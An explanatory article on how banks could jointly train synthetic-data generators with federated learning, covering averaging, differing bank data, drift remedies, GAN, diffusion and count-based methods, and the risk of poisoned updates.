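# Federated training of generative models across banks: data heterogeneity and poisoning risks

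## What banks do when they train a generator together

Federated learning trains one model on data held by several parties, without moving the data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A central server combines these changes into a new shared model, and the cycle repeats. Banks have tried this mostly with models that detect fraud. The same procedure can train a generator, a model that produces new records resembling its training data, such as fictitious card payments or loan applications. Each bank that takes part is a participant, the party that runs the server is the coordinator, and the changes that a participant sends after a round of training are its update.

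One generator has to serve all the banks, even though their data differ, sometimes a great deal. The coordinator also never sees the records, so it has limited ways to tell whether an update came from honest training, a dishonest employee, or an intruder in a bank's systems.

### Why a bank would want a shared generator

Gan Kim Yong, who chairs the Monetary Authority of Singapore, told a conference in November 2026 that stolen money can pass through several institutions within minutes while each sees only its own part of the chain, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025), a conference abstract, describes how criminals in the UK respond to tighter controls at one bank by shifting to fintechs, smaller banks and payment firms with weaker controls. Networks of mule accounts,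 whose holders pass stolen money along for someone else, are an especially clear example. So the first bank to meet a new scheme may be a small one with few records to learn from, and the big banks may have no examples of it.

The obvious remedy is to pool the banks' records in one place, as some banks have done. The same abstract describes a British programme of 2004 in which the firm Jaywing brought major banks together to share data on application fraud. Singapore is now running a pooling trial with five banks. According to Infobae's *Singapur usará IA para rastrear estafas que pasan por varios bancos* (2026), the account numbers are coded so that only the contributing bank can identify them, and the organisers will delete the data when the trial ends. The regulator, the government's technology agency and the police all support the trial, and any permanent service that follows will at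 first cover only accounts and data inside Singapore. Pooling takes that much official support even within a single country, so federated training is for banks that lack such support or want to work across a border.

Banks' uses for synthetic records are fairly well settled. In a report published by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, an expert group named three areas: enlarging data sets and correcting bias in them, testing systems and validating models, and sharing data for fraud controls. Santander already uses synthetic data internally, and one of its teams is building a generator for a whole database of linked tables, with a customer's transactions, balances and events over several months. But a generator that one bank trains alone can only imitate that bank's own data.

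A fraud detector does one job, but banks that share a generator can use its synthetic records for any job, including training models that do not lend themselves to federated averaging. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, 2026), a team from NVIDIA, three banks and a security firm chose a neural network over gradient-boosted trees partly because a server can average the parameters of neural networks, while trees have no matching parameters to average. A bank with a shared generator could sample records from it and train its trees locally. However, any fault in the generator carries over into everything the bank later builds on its output.

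Keeping records at each bank also protects them less than it seems to. *Diffusion and Flow Matching Models for Tabular Data* (2025), a survey, distinguishes keeping data local from limiting how much any single record can influence the finished generator, two requirements that people often confuse. Federated learning meets only the first requirement, so trainers who want to limit each record's influence need differential privacy, a guarantee they obtain by adding noise.

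### Five banks and one rare pattern

Suppose that five banks train a generator of transactions together. They hold ten million records in all.

| Bank | Records | Share of all records |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 6,000,000 | 0.60 |
| B | 2,000,000 | 0.20 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 0.10 |
| D | 900,000 | 0.09 |
| E | 100,000 | 0.01 |

A mule-account pattern, X, occurs in 2,000 of Bank E's records (2 percent) and in none at Banks A, B, C and D. These four larger banks would like to have examples of X before it reaches them, which is a strong reason to train a shared generator.

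### One round of federated averaging

The standard way to combine the banks' work is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017. Sattarov, Schreyer and Borth (2024), in *FedTabDiff*, applied it to a generator for financial tables. A round goes like this:

1. The coordinator sends every participant the current shared parameters, $\theta_r$, where $r$ is the number of the round.
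2. Each bank $i$ starts from $\theta_r$, trains on its own records for a while, and arrives at its own parameters, $\theta_{i,r+1}$.
3. Each bank sends these parameters (or, equivalently, the difference from $\theta_r$) to the coordinator.
4. The coordinator takes the average, giving each bank a weight in proportion to its number of records, and sends out the result as the start of the next round.

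With $n_i$ for the number of records at bank $i$ and $n$ for the total over the banks taking part, the average is

$$\theta_{r+1}=\sum_i w_i\,\theta_{i,r+1},\qquad w_i=\frac{n_i}{n}.$$

The last column of the table gives the weights used in the example. Sattarov and colleagues let the coordinator pick a subset of participants in each round. This practice dates from when the participants were phones, and with only five banks, all of them can take part in every round.

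Because the weights add up to one, averaging the parameters is the same as adding the average update to the old model:

$$\theta_{r+1}=\theta_r+\sum_i w_i\,\Delta_i,\qquad \Delta_i=\theta_{i,r+1}-\theta_r.$$

Suppose a single parameter starts at 1.00, and after local training banks A to E return 1.10, 1.20, 0.90, 1.00 and 3.00. The updates are 0.10, 0.20, −0.10, 0 and 2.00, their weighted sum is 0.11, and the new value is 1.11. Bank E's update is twenty times as large as A's but contributes only a third as much to the result (0.02 against 0.06), because E has a small weight. However, the formula does not limit what E may return. If E had returned 300 instead of 3.00, the new value would have been 4.08.

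What is the average aiming at? The error of a model on all ten million records is the size-weighted sum of its errors at the five banks. If each bank took just one gradient step on all its records before sending its parameters, the average would equal the step that a single data centre with the pooled data would take. Banks take many steps per round, to save communication, and their copies drift apart in the meantime, so the match is only approximate. Still, the target is the same one: the mixture distribution,

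$$p(x)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x),$$

where $p_i(x)$ is how often a record $x$ occurs at bank $i$.

For pattern X the sum has one term, $0.01\times 0.02=0.0002$, so a generator that reproduced the mixture perfectly would put X in 200 of every million records. X is a hundred times as common in Bank E's own records. E therefore gains nothing on X from the federation, though it may gain a lot elsewhere from the 9.9 million records it does not own. The other four banks get a few examples of X, provided that the generator learns such a rare pattern at all.

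### The kinds of generator

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and the discriminator receives a mix of real and artificial records and tries to tell them apart. Both learn from the discriminator's errors, which the discriminator adjusts to reduce and the generator adjusts to increase. *FedSyn* (Behera, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) built its federated generator this way, and *Fed-TGAN* (2021) did the same for tables. The generator never receives real records, so it learns a pattern in them only if the discriminator has learned to detect when artificial records lack that pattern.

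Diffusion models learn by repairing damage. Training takes a real record $x_0$, in numerical form, and blends in random noise $\epsilon$ at a strength $\hat\beta_t$ that grows with the step $t$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\hat\beta_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{\hat\beta_t}\;\epsilon.$$

A neural network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and predicts $\epsilon$; its loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the true noise. To generate a record, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. Wang and Ventre (2026), in *Diffusion Models in Finance*, credit the method with stable training and good coverage of the different clusters in a data set. X needs good coverage, but their claim is about diffusion models in general, and a pattern in two records out of ten thousand is a severe test of it. Sattarov and colleagues' federated generator is a diffusion model.

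An older and simpler approach generates records from counts. A marginal distribution is how often each value of one column occurs, and a joint distribution is how often values of several columns occur together. The method Private-PGM sorts numerical columns into bands, estimates a selection of these distributions, fits a statistical model that agrees with them, and draws new records from it. Adding noise to the counts protects individual records. Counts suit a federation because the pooled count is the sum of the banks' counts, so larger banks weigh more. *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* (2026) applied this approach to gene measurements from patients, which are very different from payments. Several data holders encrypted their inputs, and servers computed on the encrypted values. The results took as little as a few minutes and matched the quality of central training. The method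 can miss fraud, however. If X shows only in a combination of four columns and the model counts pairs, the counts barely reflect the 2,000 records at E.

The fourth family generates a customer's history one transaction at a time, much as a language model generates text. This suits mule accounts, where the suspicious sign is often the order of events (money arrives, then leaves within the hour) rather than any single transaction. *PersonaLedger* (2026) pairs a large language model, which proposes the next transaction from a description of an invented customer, with a rule engine that updates the customer's balance, enforces financial rules and prompts the model for the next feasible step. It produced a public dataset of 30 million transactions from 23,000 invented customers. The rule engine addresses a weakness of GANs, which capture correlations between columns but often break hard constraints.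 PersonaLedger is not a federated system, and its appeal is that it does not need private training data. Banks that wanted to fine-tune a sequence model on their own customers' histories could average its parameters as they would for any other neural network.

### How the banks' data differ

Heterogeneity means differences between the participants' data. Behera and colleagues list four kinds among the usual technical challenges when data come from different organisations. All four matter more for a generator than for a detector, because a generator has to model the whole joint distribution accurately, while a detector needs only the features that separate fraud from the rest.

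The most obvious difference between the banks is size. Bank A has sixty times as many records as bank E, so federated averaging gives its updates sixty times the weight.

The distribution of features also differs between banks, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, retail banks handle small, frequent payments, while corporate banks handle large, rare ones. Roth and colleagues built this difference into their five simulated sites, where the average payment was about $25,000 at one and $1.77 million at another.

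Label differences, or prior probability shift, mean that banks differ in how common each kind of outcome is. A card issuer may see mostly stolen card numbers, while a bank that opens accounts online sees mostly money mules. Banks can differ in this way even when their overall fraud rates are similar. At Roth and colleagues' sites, the rate stayed between 0.50 and 0.60 percent, but each site had its own mix of fraud types. Pattern X, present at one bank and absent from four, is the extreme case.

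The last kind, concept shift, is the worst for a generator because the columns relate to each other differently from bank to bank. Suppose a large night-time transfer to a new payee turns out to be fraud in 20 percent of cases at bank A, whose customers are mostly salaried, and in 2 percent at bank C, which serves importers who pay suppliers in other time zones. If A has 30,000 such transfers and C has 10,000, the mixture contains 6,200 frauds among 40,000, or 15.5 percent. A generator that learned this mixture perfectly would reproduce a rate that holds at neither bank, and a detector that C trained on its output would flag many importers. More training does not help. The generator would need an input specifying which bank, or which type of customer, a record should come from.

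Heterogeneity differs from poisoning in how the update is produced. A heterogeneous bank sends an update that truthfully reflects unusual records, while a poisoner alters its records (data poisoning) or the update itself (model poisoning) to damage or steer the shared model. The coordinator can't see how an update was produced, because it receives only the update or, with secure aggregation, only the sum of all updates. Bank E's honest training on X pushes some parameters in a direction that no other bank supports, and an intruder at bank D who planted a few thousand forged records could produce a very similar push. A coordinator that discards unusual updates will stop some of the forgeries, but it will also remove X, the reason for inviting E, from the generator.

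### What banks have tried

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran the largest public test. In September 2025, it reported on experiments with 13 financial institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo (Swift, 2025). In one, participants checked intelligence on suspicious accounts across borders in real time. In the other, which used federated learning, a model trained on ten million artificial transactions between the participants was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift's announcement didn't give the detection rates behind this ratio, and a low rate is easier to double than a high one. Swift planned to add participants and then run a second phase on real transactions.

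A project in Turkey is due to use real data from the start of its end-to-end tests. Habertürk's *KKB ve Koç Üniversitesi’nden kredi başvuru sahteciliğini önlemede yapay zekâ iş birliği* reports that the credit bureau KKB and an artificial intelligence centre at Koç University signed a protocol in October 2026 for federated fraud detection with five banks. KKB will coordinate, each bank will keep its records, and the partners will assess methods for protecting privacy during the joint training. There are no results yet.

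Both projects train fraud detectors, not generators, and the artificial transactions in Swift's test were training input. The experiment by Roth and colleagues also trained detectors, but it has published numbers. They score detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of frauds that the detector finds). Models that each site trained alone averaged 0.643, the federated model reached 0.903, and a model trained on the pooled data reached 0.925. Sites also scored above 0.94 on types of fraud that were missing from their own records. That last figure is the best evidence so far that banks can share knowledge of a pattern like X through parameters alone, but the conditions were easy. The data were simulated, simple rules defined the frauds, and every site held 200,000 records, so the site with examples of a given fraud had a fifth of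 the data rather than a hundredth. The team also assumed that every participant was honest and did not test poisoning.

Feedzai (2026) sells shared detection to banks as a fraud score that draws on its transaction network, and it describes the underlying system as federated. In its marketing, Feedzai claims to detect four times more fraud than traditional rule-based systems. Because the product is a score, banks cannot sample records from it.

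There is much less evidence on generators. The closest early proposal is FedSyn, by Behera and colleagues at J.P. Morgan, in which several institutions train GANs on their own data, add random noise to the parameters for privacy, and send them to a server, which takes a weighted average. The team had finance in mind but tested the idea with three simulated participants on two public collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (photographs of objects). In the digit experiment, one participant held the digits 0 to 2, another 3 to 6 and the last 7 to 9, with 15,000, 20,000 and 15,000 images and weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The shared generator produced all ten digits, although no participant had more than four of them.

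This is a small-scale example of pattern X, but with the data split much more evenly. The smallest participant had 30 percent of the data, and every digit was common in at least one participant's share. Behera and colleagues measured the distance between FedSyn's images and those of a centrally trained GAN, where lower is better. On the digits, the distance rose with the amount of noise, slowly from 23.43 to 28.96 and then abruptly to 111.63. On the photographs, it fell from 12.58 to 8.84 when the noise grew tenfold, then rose sharply as more noise was added. Extra noise should not improve a generator, so small differences in this distance probably mean little.

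*FedSyn*, a J.P. Morgan news page from January 2025, describes a framework that could run on the bank's blockchain network for information exchange but was not in production. *Fed-TGAN* was closer to use in 2021, when its developers reported that a Fortune 500 financial institution was testing the prototype. For test data closer to banking, Sattarov and colleagues, one of whom works at the German central bank, used 238,894 payments by departments of the city of Philadelphia, each with ten categorical columns and one amount. The payments are real, but they include no mule accounts, and the departments, unlike banks, are not competitors.

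As of December 2026, no one appears to have publicly announced a generator that several banks trained together and now use. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because banks have little reason to advertise one.

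## Agreeing on data encoding and choosing a generator

Before the banks can average their models' parameters, they have to agree on how to encode their records as numbers. A neural network receives a payment as a list of numbers, and averaging two banks' parameters makes sense only if each position in the list stands for the same thing at both. Banks that prepare their data separately will almost never choose the same encoding by chance.

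### How separate encodings clash

Errors in encoding categories are the hardest to notice. One-hot encoding gives each category its own position in the list, with a 1 if the record belongs to that category and a 0 otherwise. An embedding replaces each category with a few numbers that are adjusted during training; the diffusion generator of Sattarov and colleagues uses two per category. Both methods start by numbering the categories, which standard software does alphabetically or in order of appearance. Number 3 may therefore be "card payment" at bank A and "cash withdrawal" at bank C. Averaging then mixes the parameters for the two categories, and no error message appears because the lists have the same length. If the lengths differ, the averaging step crashes, which is preferable because it alerts someone to the problem.

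Amounts need rescaling, because networks train badly on raw values that run from 1 to 10 million. The usual method subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If each bank uses its own mean and standard deviation, an input of 0 represents that bank's average payment, which differed about seventyfold between two of Roth and colleagues' simulated sites. The generator has to convert its output back into money, and no single conversion is right for every bank.

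Converting all payments to one currency at the day's rate hides round sums, which can be a clue to fraud. For example, a payment of exactly 500 euros becomes an unremarkable number of dollars. It is safer to keep the original currency as a separate column and mark round amounts before converting.

Some columns also mix numbers with categories, which the survey *Diffusion and Flow Matching Models for Tabular Data* lists separately from the problem of a table having different types of columns. For example, "days since the last payment to this payee" is a number unless there was no earlier payment, which one bank may store as 0, another as −1 and a third as a blank. Most generators for tables cannot train on blanks, according to the survey, so the banks need one rule for filling them and a marker for values that were missing.

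### Agreeing on an encoding without sharing records

The banks can agree on most of the encoding without sharing customer data. A written specification can fix the columns, units and treatment of blanks. For categories, the banks can start from public code lists, such as the standard codes for currencies and merchant types, and map their internal codes onto those, using "other" for anything that does not fit. Where no public list exists, each bank can submit its own, and the coordinator takes the union. These lists can also reveal client information, such as a product code that exists for one corporate client, so each bank should fold its rarest codes into "other" before submitting its list.

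Numerical columns do require some information about the data. One way is to encode each amount by its rank in the pooled data, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and the banks can find these ranks from counts:

1. The coordinator proposes a fine grid of amounts.
2. Each bank counts its records in every cell of the grid, adds noise if the banks want to protect single records, and sends the counts.
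3. The coordinator adds the counts up, computes the share of all records below each grid point, and sends this table to everyone.

Suppose the share of payments below $1,000 is 70 percent at bank A, 60 at B, 20 at C, 50 at D and 80 at E. With the banks' weights, the pooled share is 0.42 + 0.12 + 0.02 + 0.045 + 0.008 = 0.613, so all five banks encode $1,000 as 0.613. Sending medians would not work, because the pooled median is not the average of the banks' medians. Finally, every bank can encode and decode the same few invented records and compare the results.

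The published experiments mostly skip this stage, except for *Fed-TGAN*, which made private encoding one of its two main features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeteroFedSyn*, assume that everyone already knows the possible values of each column, and they divide numerical columns into 100 bands. Sattarov and colleagues encode numbers by rank but do not specify which party computes the ranks. A simulation can skip this stage without harming its results because all the data start out on one machine. Real banks will get worse results than these experiments to the extent that their agreed encoding is worse than one computed from the pooled records.

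A false entry at this stage does damage that later steps cannot undo. Suppose that genuine payments run from 0 to $1 million and the banks agree on 100 equal bands, each $10,000 wide. If one bank then reports a largest payment of $1 billion, the bands become $10 million wide and every genuine payment falls into the first. The other banks train on a column that no longer distinguishes between genuine payments, and a coordinator who inspects their updates finds nothing wrong because the banks computed them correctly. Ranks computed from summed counts are less vulnerable. A bank that contributes 1 percent of the counts can shift any pooled share by at most one percentage point, provided that it cannot inflate its number of records. An invented category does less harm at first, but it remains in the encoding. It enlarges every table of counts that includes the column, noise fills the new cells,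 and the finished generator may produce records in a category that no bank has. Setting fixed limits on ranges and on the number of new categories before any bank reports its values would stop the crudest of these entries.

### Why the copies drift apart

During the many local steps of a round, each copy of the model moves towards the parameters that suit its own bank, which is known as drift.

One parameter and two banks are enough to see the effect. Let the banks have equal weights and the losses

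$$f_1(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\theta^2,\qquad f_2(\theta)=\tfrac92\,(\theta-10)^2.$$

Bank 1's loss is lowest at $\theta=0$ and bank 2's at $\theta=10$. Bank 2's loss has nine times the curvature, so the same distance from the minimum raises it nine times as much, and the average of the two losses is lowest at $\theta=9$. Each local step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient, which multiplies bank 1's distance from 0 by 0.9 and bank 2's distance from 10 by 0.1.

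Now start a round at the right answer, 9. After one step bank 1 returns 8.1 and bank 2 returns 9.9, and the average is still 9. After 20 steps bank 1 returns 1.09 and bank 2 returns 10.00, and the average is 5.55. Further rounds do not repair this. For $K$ local steps of size $\eta$, curvatures $a_i$ and local optima $m_i$, the shared parameter settles at

$$\theta=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(1-r_i^{K})\,m_i}{\sum_i w_i\,(1-r_i^{K})},\qquad r_i=1-\eta a_i .$$

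| Local steps per round | Shared parameter settles at | Average loss there |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.00 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 7.09 | 31.6 |
| 20 | 5.32 | 56.3 |
| Until each copy converges | 5.00 | 62.5 |

With one step, bank 2's steep loss moves its copy further, so the average reflects how sensitive that loss is to the parameter. With many steps, both copies reach their own optimum, and the average depends only on where those optima are. If both banks had the same curvature, the formula would give the right answer for any number of steps. Different optima alone therefore don't bias the result, but in a neural network the curvatures will differ almost everywhere. For example, a parameter that handles foreign-currency payments matters a lot to a bank for importers and hardly at all to a savings bank.

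Averaging neural networks raises a further problem that this example lacks, because networks with quite different parameters can perform equally well, for instance when two neurons swap roles. If $\theta=-1$ and $\theta=1$ both work well and $\theta=0$ works badly, averaging two good copies can produce a model that fits neither bank's data. Starting every round from the same parameters reduces this risk, but long local training increases it.

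Bank size also affects how much each bank's copy of the model changes before averaging, because many implementations fix the number of passes over the data instead of the number of steps. In batches of 512 records, one pass takes bank A about 11,700 steps and bank E about 195. A's copy therefore changes much more, and the average then gives it sixty times the weight of E's, so A's size counts twice. Running the same number of steps at every bank avoids this.

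### Remedies for drift

The simplest remedy is to take fewer local steps per round. Federated averaging uses many because it was developed for phones, where sending data is slow, but banks have better connections. The network of Sattarov and colleagues has four layers of 1,024 neurons, or roughly 3 million parameters, which take up 13 megabytes. They trained it for up to 1,000 rounds of 20 steps. To take the same 20,000 steps one per round, each bank would have to upload about 250 gigabytes over the whole training, which is routine for a data centre. Hiding the updates with cryptography would add overhead. Smaller steps also help. In the two-bank example, reducing the step size from 0.1 to 0.01 while keeping 20 local steps brings the shared parameter to 8.23.

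FedProx, which Tian Li and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a penalty to each bank's loss for leaving the shared model:

$$f_i(\theta)+\frac{\mu}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta_r\rVert^2 .$$

The constant $\mu$ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the parameters back towards $\theta_r$, their values at the start of the round. If both banks in the example minimise this penalised loss completely, $\mu=1$ gives a final value of 6.43 and $\mu=10$ gives 8.39. Raising $\mu$ reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and it also slows training. At $\mu=10$, each round closes only 28 percent of the remaining distance to the final value.

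SCAFFOLD, from Karimireddy and colleagues (2020), removes the bias with correction terms. Each bank keeps an estimate $c_i$ of its own gradient at the shared model, the coordinator keeps the average $c$ of these estimates, and a local step becomes

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\bigl(\nabla f_i(\theta)-c_i+c\bigr).$$

At $\theta=9$, bank 1's gradient is 9, bank 2's is −9 and the average is 0. The correction makes both banks' gradients exactly zero, so neither copy moves, however many steps it takes. In practice, gradients are noisier because they come from small batches, and the corrections are always slightly out of date. Sending the corrections also roughly doubles the uploads. The coordinator has to accept each correction without being able to verify it, and each one affects the local training of every other bank.

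Banks can also keep some layers local and average only the rest. This suits parts of the network that should differ between banks, such as the scaling of amounts, but it leaves each bank with a different generator. If the layers that turn internal signals into the mule-account pattern X stay at bank E, the other four banks cannot produce X and gain little from E's participation. Local layers suit detectors better, because each bank only needs good predictions on its own customers.

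Banks can measure which layers diverge most between their copies of the model. *Beyond Uniform Compression* (Li and Khalil, 2026) starts from the observation that layers differ in how far participants' copies diverge and in how much compression harms them. Each participant keeps a running average of the squared gradient in every layer and uses its upload allowance on the layers where this average is large. Li and Khalil tested the method on a diffusion generator for tables, including one of credit-card defaults, with 20 participants that differed in size and in their share of defaults. The gain over uniform compression was largest when participants could send only 5 to 25 percent of a full update. The method saves bandwidth without correcting drift, but banks could use the same layer-by-layer averages to decide which layers to train for fewer steps.

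### Adversarial networks

A GAN suffers from differing banks in a way that goes beyond drift, because each local discriminator receives real records from only one bank.

Consider pattern X again, which makes up 2 percent of bank E's records and occurs nowhere else. At bank A, the discriminator never meets a real record with X, so it learns that X is a sure sign of an artificial record, and A's copy of the generator learns to avoid it. Banks B, C and D do the same. Suppose that the discriminators are perfect, that they stay at their banks and that the banks are otherwise alike. With the original GAN loss, the share $q$ of X in the generator's output then settles where

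$$0.99\,\log 2+0.01\,\log\frac{2q}{0.02+q}\approx 0 .$$

The first term is the pressure against X from the four banks that lack it, and the second is the support from E. The solution is $q\approx 0.01\times 2^{-99}$, so the generator produces effectively no X, although X makes up 0.0002 of the pooled data. Averaging the discriminators every round reduces this effect because each one then starts with some information from the other banks, but it loses that information as local training continues. No digit in the experiment by Behera and colleagues was at such a disadvantage, because none belonged to a participant as small as E. A dishonest bank can apply the same pressure deliberately.

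In *GTV*, Zhao, van Moorsel and colleagues (2023) address a related problem that arises when a bank and a shop hold different columns about the same customers. They argue that if each party had only its own discriminator, nothing would check the correlations between the bank's columns and the shop's. They therefore put a second part of the discriminator on a server, where it receives processed signals from all parties. Banks with the same columns and different customers could in principle do the same, but they would have to send signals derived from individual records.

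In *FLAIM*, Maddock, Cormode and Maple (2024) provide the best measurements of how much federation degrades a GAN. They trained CTGAN, a GAN for tabular data, once on pooled data and once across 100 participants, and did the same with a method that works from counts. All four versions had the same formal privacy guarantee. The score below is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable real records outside the training data are under a model, so lower is better.

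| Data set | GAN, pooled | GAN, federated | Counts, pooled | Counts, federated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult (census records) | 28.6 | 37.1 | 19.2 | 20.9 |
| Credit | 27.6 | 83.8 | 15.6 | 16.2 |
| Covtype (forest cover) | 45.9 | 62.7 | 40.9 | 41.6 |

Federation lowered the GAN's results by between 8 and 56 points and the count method's by less than 2. Differing data does not explain all of the GAN's drop. The GAN needed the equivalent of 500 rounds where the count method needed 10, so the noise added for privacy had many more chances to hurt it. Banks that need such a privacy guarantee would face this problem too.

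### Diffusion models

A diffusion model has no opponent to train against, which makes it steadier. It still depends on averaging. What the coordinator averages are the parameters of the noise predictors, and the best noise predictor for the pooled data has a particular relation to the banks' own predictors:

$$\epsilon^*(x_t)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_{i,t}(x_t)\,\epsilon_i^*(x_t)}{\sum_i w_i\,p_{i,t}(x_t)},$$

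where $\epsilon_i^*$ is the ideal predictor for bank $i$ and $p_{i,t}(x_t)$ is how often the noisy record $x_t$ occurs there. So the pooled predictor should rely on each bank in proportion to how likely it is that this record came from that bank. For a slightly noisy example of X, that means bank E almost alone, even though E's weight in the average is 0.01. A single network can learn to do this if it trains on gradients from all the banks at once. If each copy first trains for a long time on its own bank, the average just mixes the predictors in fixed proportions, very roughly, and E's knowledge of X counts for 1 percent.

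Hahn and Lee (2025), in *Diffusion Federated Dataset*, report that parameter averaging often fails to train diffusion models stably when the participants' data differ. They keep the local models separate and sample from a mixture of them, so the models are combined only when records are generated. This avoids drift entirely, but every bank's model must be available for sampling, and a model trained on only one bank's records reveals more about that bank than an averaged model does.

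FedTabDiff, by Sattarov and colleagues, uses plain size-weighted averaging with all five participants in every round. The team split each of two data sets by the five commonest values of one column. For the Philadelphia city payments this was a type of document number, and the participants held from 16,831 to 93,119 records. For 101,767 hospital records of diabetes patients it was the age group, with 9,685 to 26,068 records each. They compared the federated generator with five generators that each participant trained alone, and scored all of them against the whole data set:

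| Measure (higher is better) | Payments: best local model | Payments: federated | Diabetes: best local model | Diabetes: federated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fidelity | 0.394 | 0.590 | 0.331 | 0.720 |
| Utility | 0.430 | 0.837 | 0.281 | 0.265 |
| Coverage | 0.898 | 0.944 | 0.946 | 0.906 |

Fidelity measures how closely the generated data match the real data in single columns and pairs of columns. Utility is the average accuracy, on real records, of five kinds of classifier trained on generated ones. Coverage is the share of real categories, and of the range of real numbers, that appears in the output. According to the paper's summary, the federated model did better on every measure, but on the diabetes data it did worse on two of the three, and even the worst local model had better coverage. Sattarov and colleagues suggest that the local models scattered categories at random, which inflates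 coverage, and that the federated model reproduces the overall shape of a distribution but misses rare entries. If so, X is the kind of entry it would miss. The smallest participant in the payments data had 8 percent of the records, eight times bank E's share.

The comparison also lacks a generator trained on the pooled records, so it shows that federation beats training alone but not how much drift hurt the results. Nor does it show how the choice of 20 local steps affected them. *Federated Diffusion Modeling with Differential Privacy for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024), by the same three researchers, later added a formal privacy guarantee to the method.

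Models that generate a customer's history one transaction at a time have the same averaging problem, and the banks must also agree in advance on a shared vocabulary of transaction codes.

### Counts instead of parameters

Methods that work from counts have no parameters to average, and adding up counts is exact however different the banks are. However, the banks can choose the wrong tables of counts to collect. Twenty columns form 190 pairs, and if the banks add noise to protect individual records, collecting a table for every pair requires so much noise in each that none is useful.

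HeteroFedSyn makes this choice for pairs of columns, in four steps:

1. Each bank computes its table for every column and every pair. It compresses the pair tables with a random matrix that all the banks share, adds noise and sends everything to the coordinator.
2. The coordinator adds the tables up, weighting by size, and scores each pair by the distance $\lVert M_{a,b}-M_a\times M_b\rVert_2$ between the joint table $M_{a,b}$ and the table that would result if columns $a$ and $b$ were independent.
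3. It picks pairs whose dependence matters more than the noise that another table would add, and the banks send those tables again with less noise.
4. It builds synthetic records that match the tables collected so far. In the adaptive version it then rescores the remaining pairs, because a pair that the records already reproduce is not worth collecting.

The order of steps 1 and 2 matters. In an example from Li and colleagues, one data holder has 40 percent adult men, 40 percent teenage girls, and 10 percent each of adult women and teenage boys. At a second holder, the 40 and 10 percent shares are swapped. Gender and age are strongly related at both, but each group makes up 25 percent of the pooled data, so the relation vanishes. A coordinator that asked each holder for its strongest pairs would waste a noisy measurement on a table that is uninformative about the pool. Li and colleagues therefore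 add the holders' tables before scoring the pairs. The example is also a case of concept shift. A generator faithful to the pool will draw gender and age independently, which is wrong at both holders even when the tables are added correctly.

With five participants and a privacy budget of $\epsilon=1$ (smaller is stricter), the adaptive version estimated the share of Adult records in a given range with an average error of 0.009. PrivSyn, the method it builds on, had an error of 0.004 with pooled data, and collecting every pair without selection gave 0.031. Classifier performance fell less, with an average F1 of 0.718 against 0.743. These runs split the data evenly. Li and colleagues found similar quality with unequal sizes and with participants that had only high or only low earners, but they tested those splits only on Adult. Unequal sizes do raise the noise in their scheme, because its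 variance is proportional to $\sum_i w_i^2$. That sum is 0.20 for five equal banks and 0.42 for banks A to E.

FLAIM works with tables of up to three columns and lets the participants choose which ones to measure. It adapts AIM, a centralized method that repeatedly looks for the table that the current synthetic data reproduce worst, measures it with noise and refits its model. In the simplest federated version, each participant looks for the worst table by comparing the synthetic data with its own records. This leads to another form of drift, because once the shared model fits the pool well, the tables that look worst to a participant are those where its own records are unusual. Participants submit those tables, and the model moves away from the pool.

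Maddock and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of how unusual the participant is. The exact amount would be the distance between its table and the pooled one, which nobody knows. They use the average distance over the single columns in the table, which the participants can estimate jointly with noise. The test had 100 participants, which the team formed by clustering similar records, and a random 10 percent of them took part in each of ten rounds. On Adult, the average error over 64 three-column tables was:

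| Method | Error |
|---|---:|
| Participants choose, no correction | 0.80 |
| Participants choose, with correction | 0.43 |
| Servers choose from encrypted shares of the participants' tables | 0.42 |
| Central, all records | 0.20 |

The third method has no drift, so the gap between 0.42 and 0.20 comes from sampling the participants. When only a tenth of them take part in each round, ten rounds miss many of them, and the counts cover only a sample. The gap almost closed when at least half took part per round. The five banks can avoid this problem because all of them can take part every time. If they did sample, leaving out E in the decisive round would set the count of X to zero. The encrypted method required about 1,300 times the traffic per participant on Adult, when each method ran for its best number of rounds, but five banks could handle that more easily than thousands of phones.

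Neither method is likely to find X, though, if it appears only in a combination of four columns. They would probably not select even a table with the right four columns, because the absence of X adds at most 0.0004 to the pooled distance used to choose tables. At E alone it adds as much as 0.04, so E might well choose that table. FLAIM's correction then makes that choice less likely if the columns are unusual at E. The banks could agree to collect a particular table, but they would already have to know which columns to look at.

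### FITS and the limits of unequal sizes

Cao, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Faithful Federated Tabular Data Synthesis*, describe a method called FITS that neither averages parameters nor sorts numbers into bands. It generates a record column by column. For each new column it asks how that column is distributed among real records that resemble the part of the synthetic record generated so far:

1. The coordinator sends out the partial record. Each participant gives its own records weights according to how similar they are and returns a small matrix that summarises them.
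2. The coordinator adds the matrices, inverts the sum and sends back one row of the inverse. With it, each participant computes its contribution to the share of similar records below each of 300 grid values.
3. The coordinator adds these contributions to get the distribution of the new column, and draws a value from it.

Categories are encoded as numbers. Category 3, for example, becomes a random number between 2 and 3, and rounding up recovers it. This places categories 3 and 4 next to each other even if they are unrelated, so FITS gives less weight to records whose category does not match.

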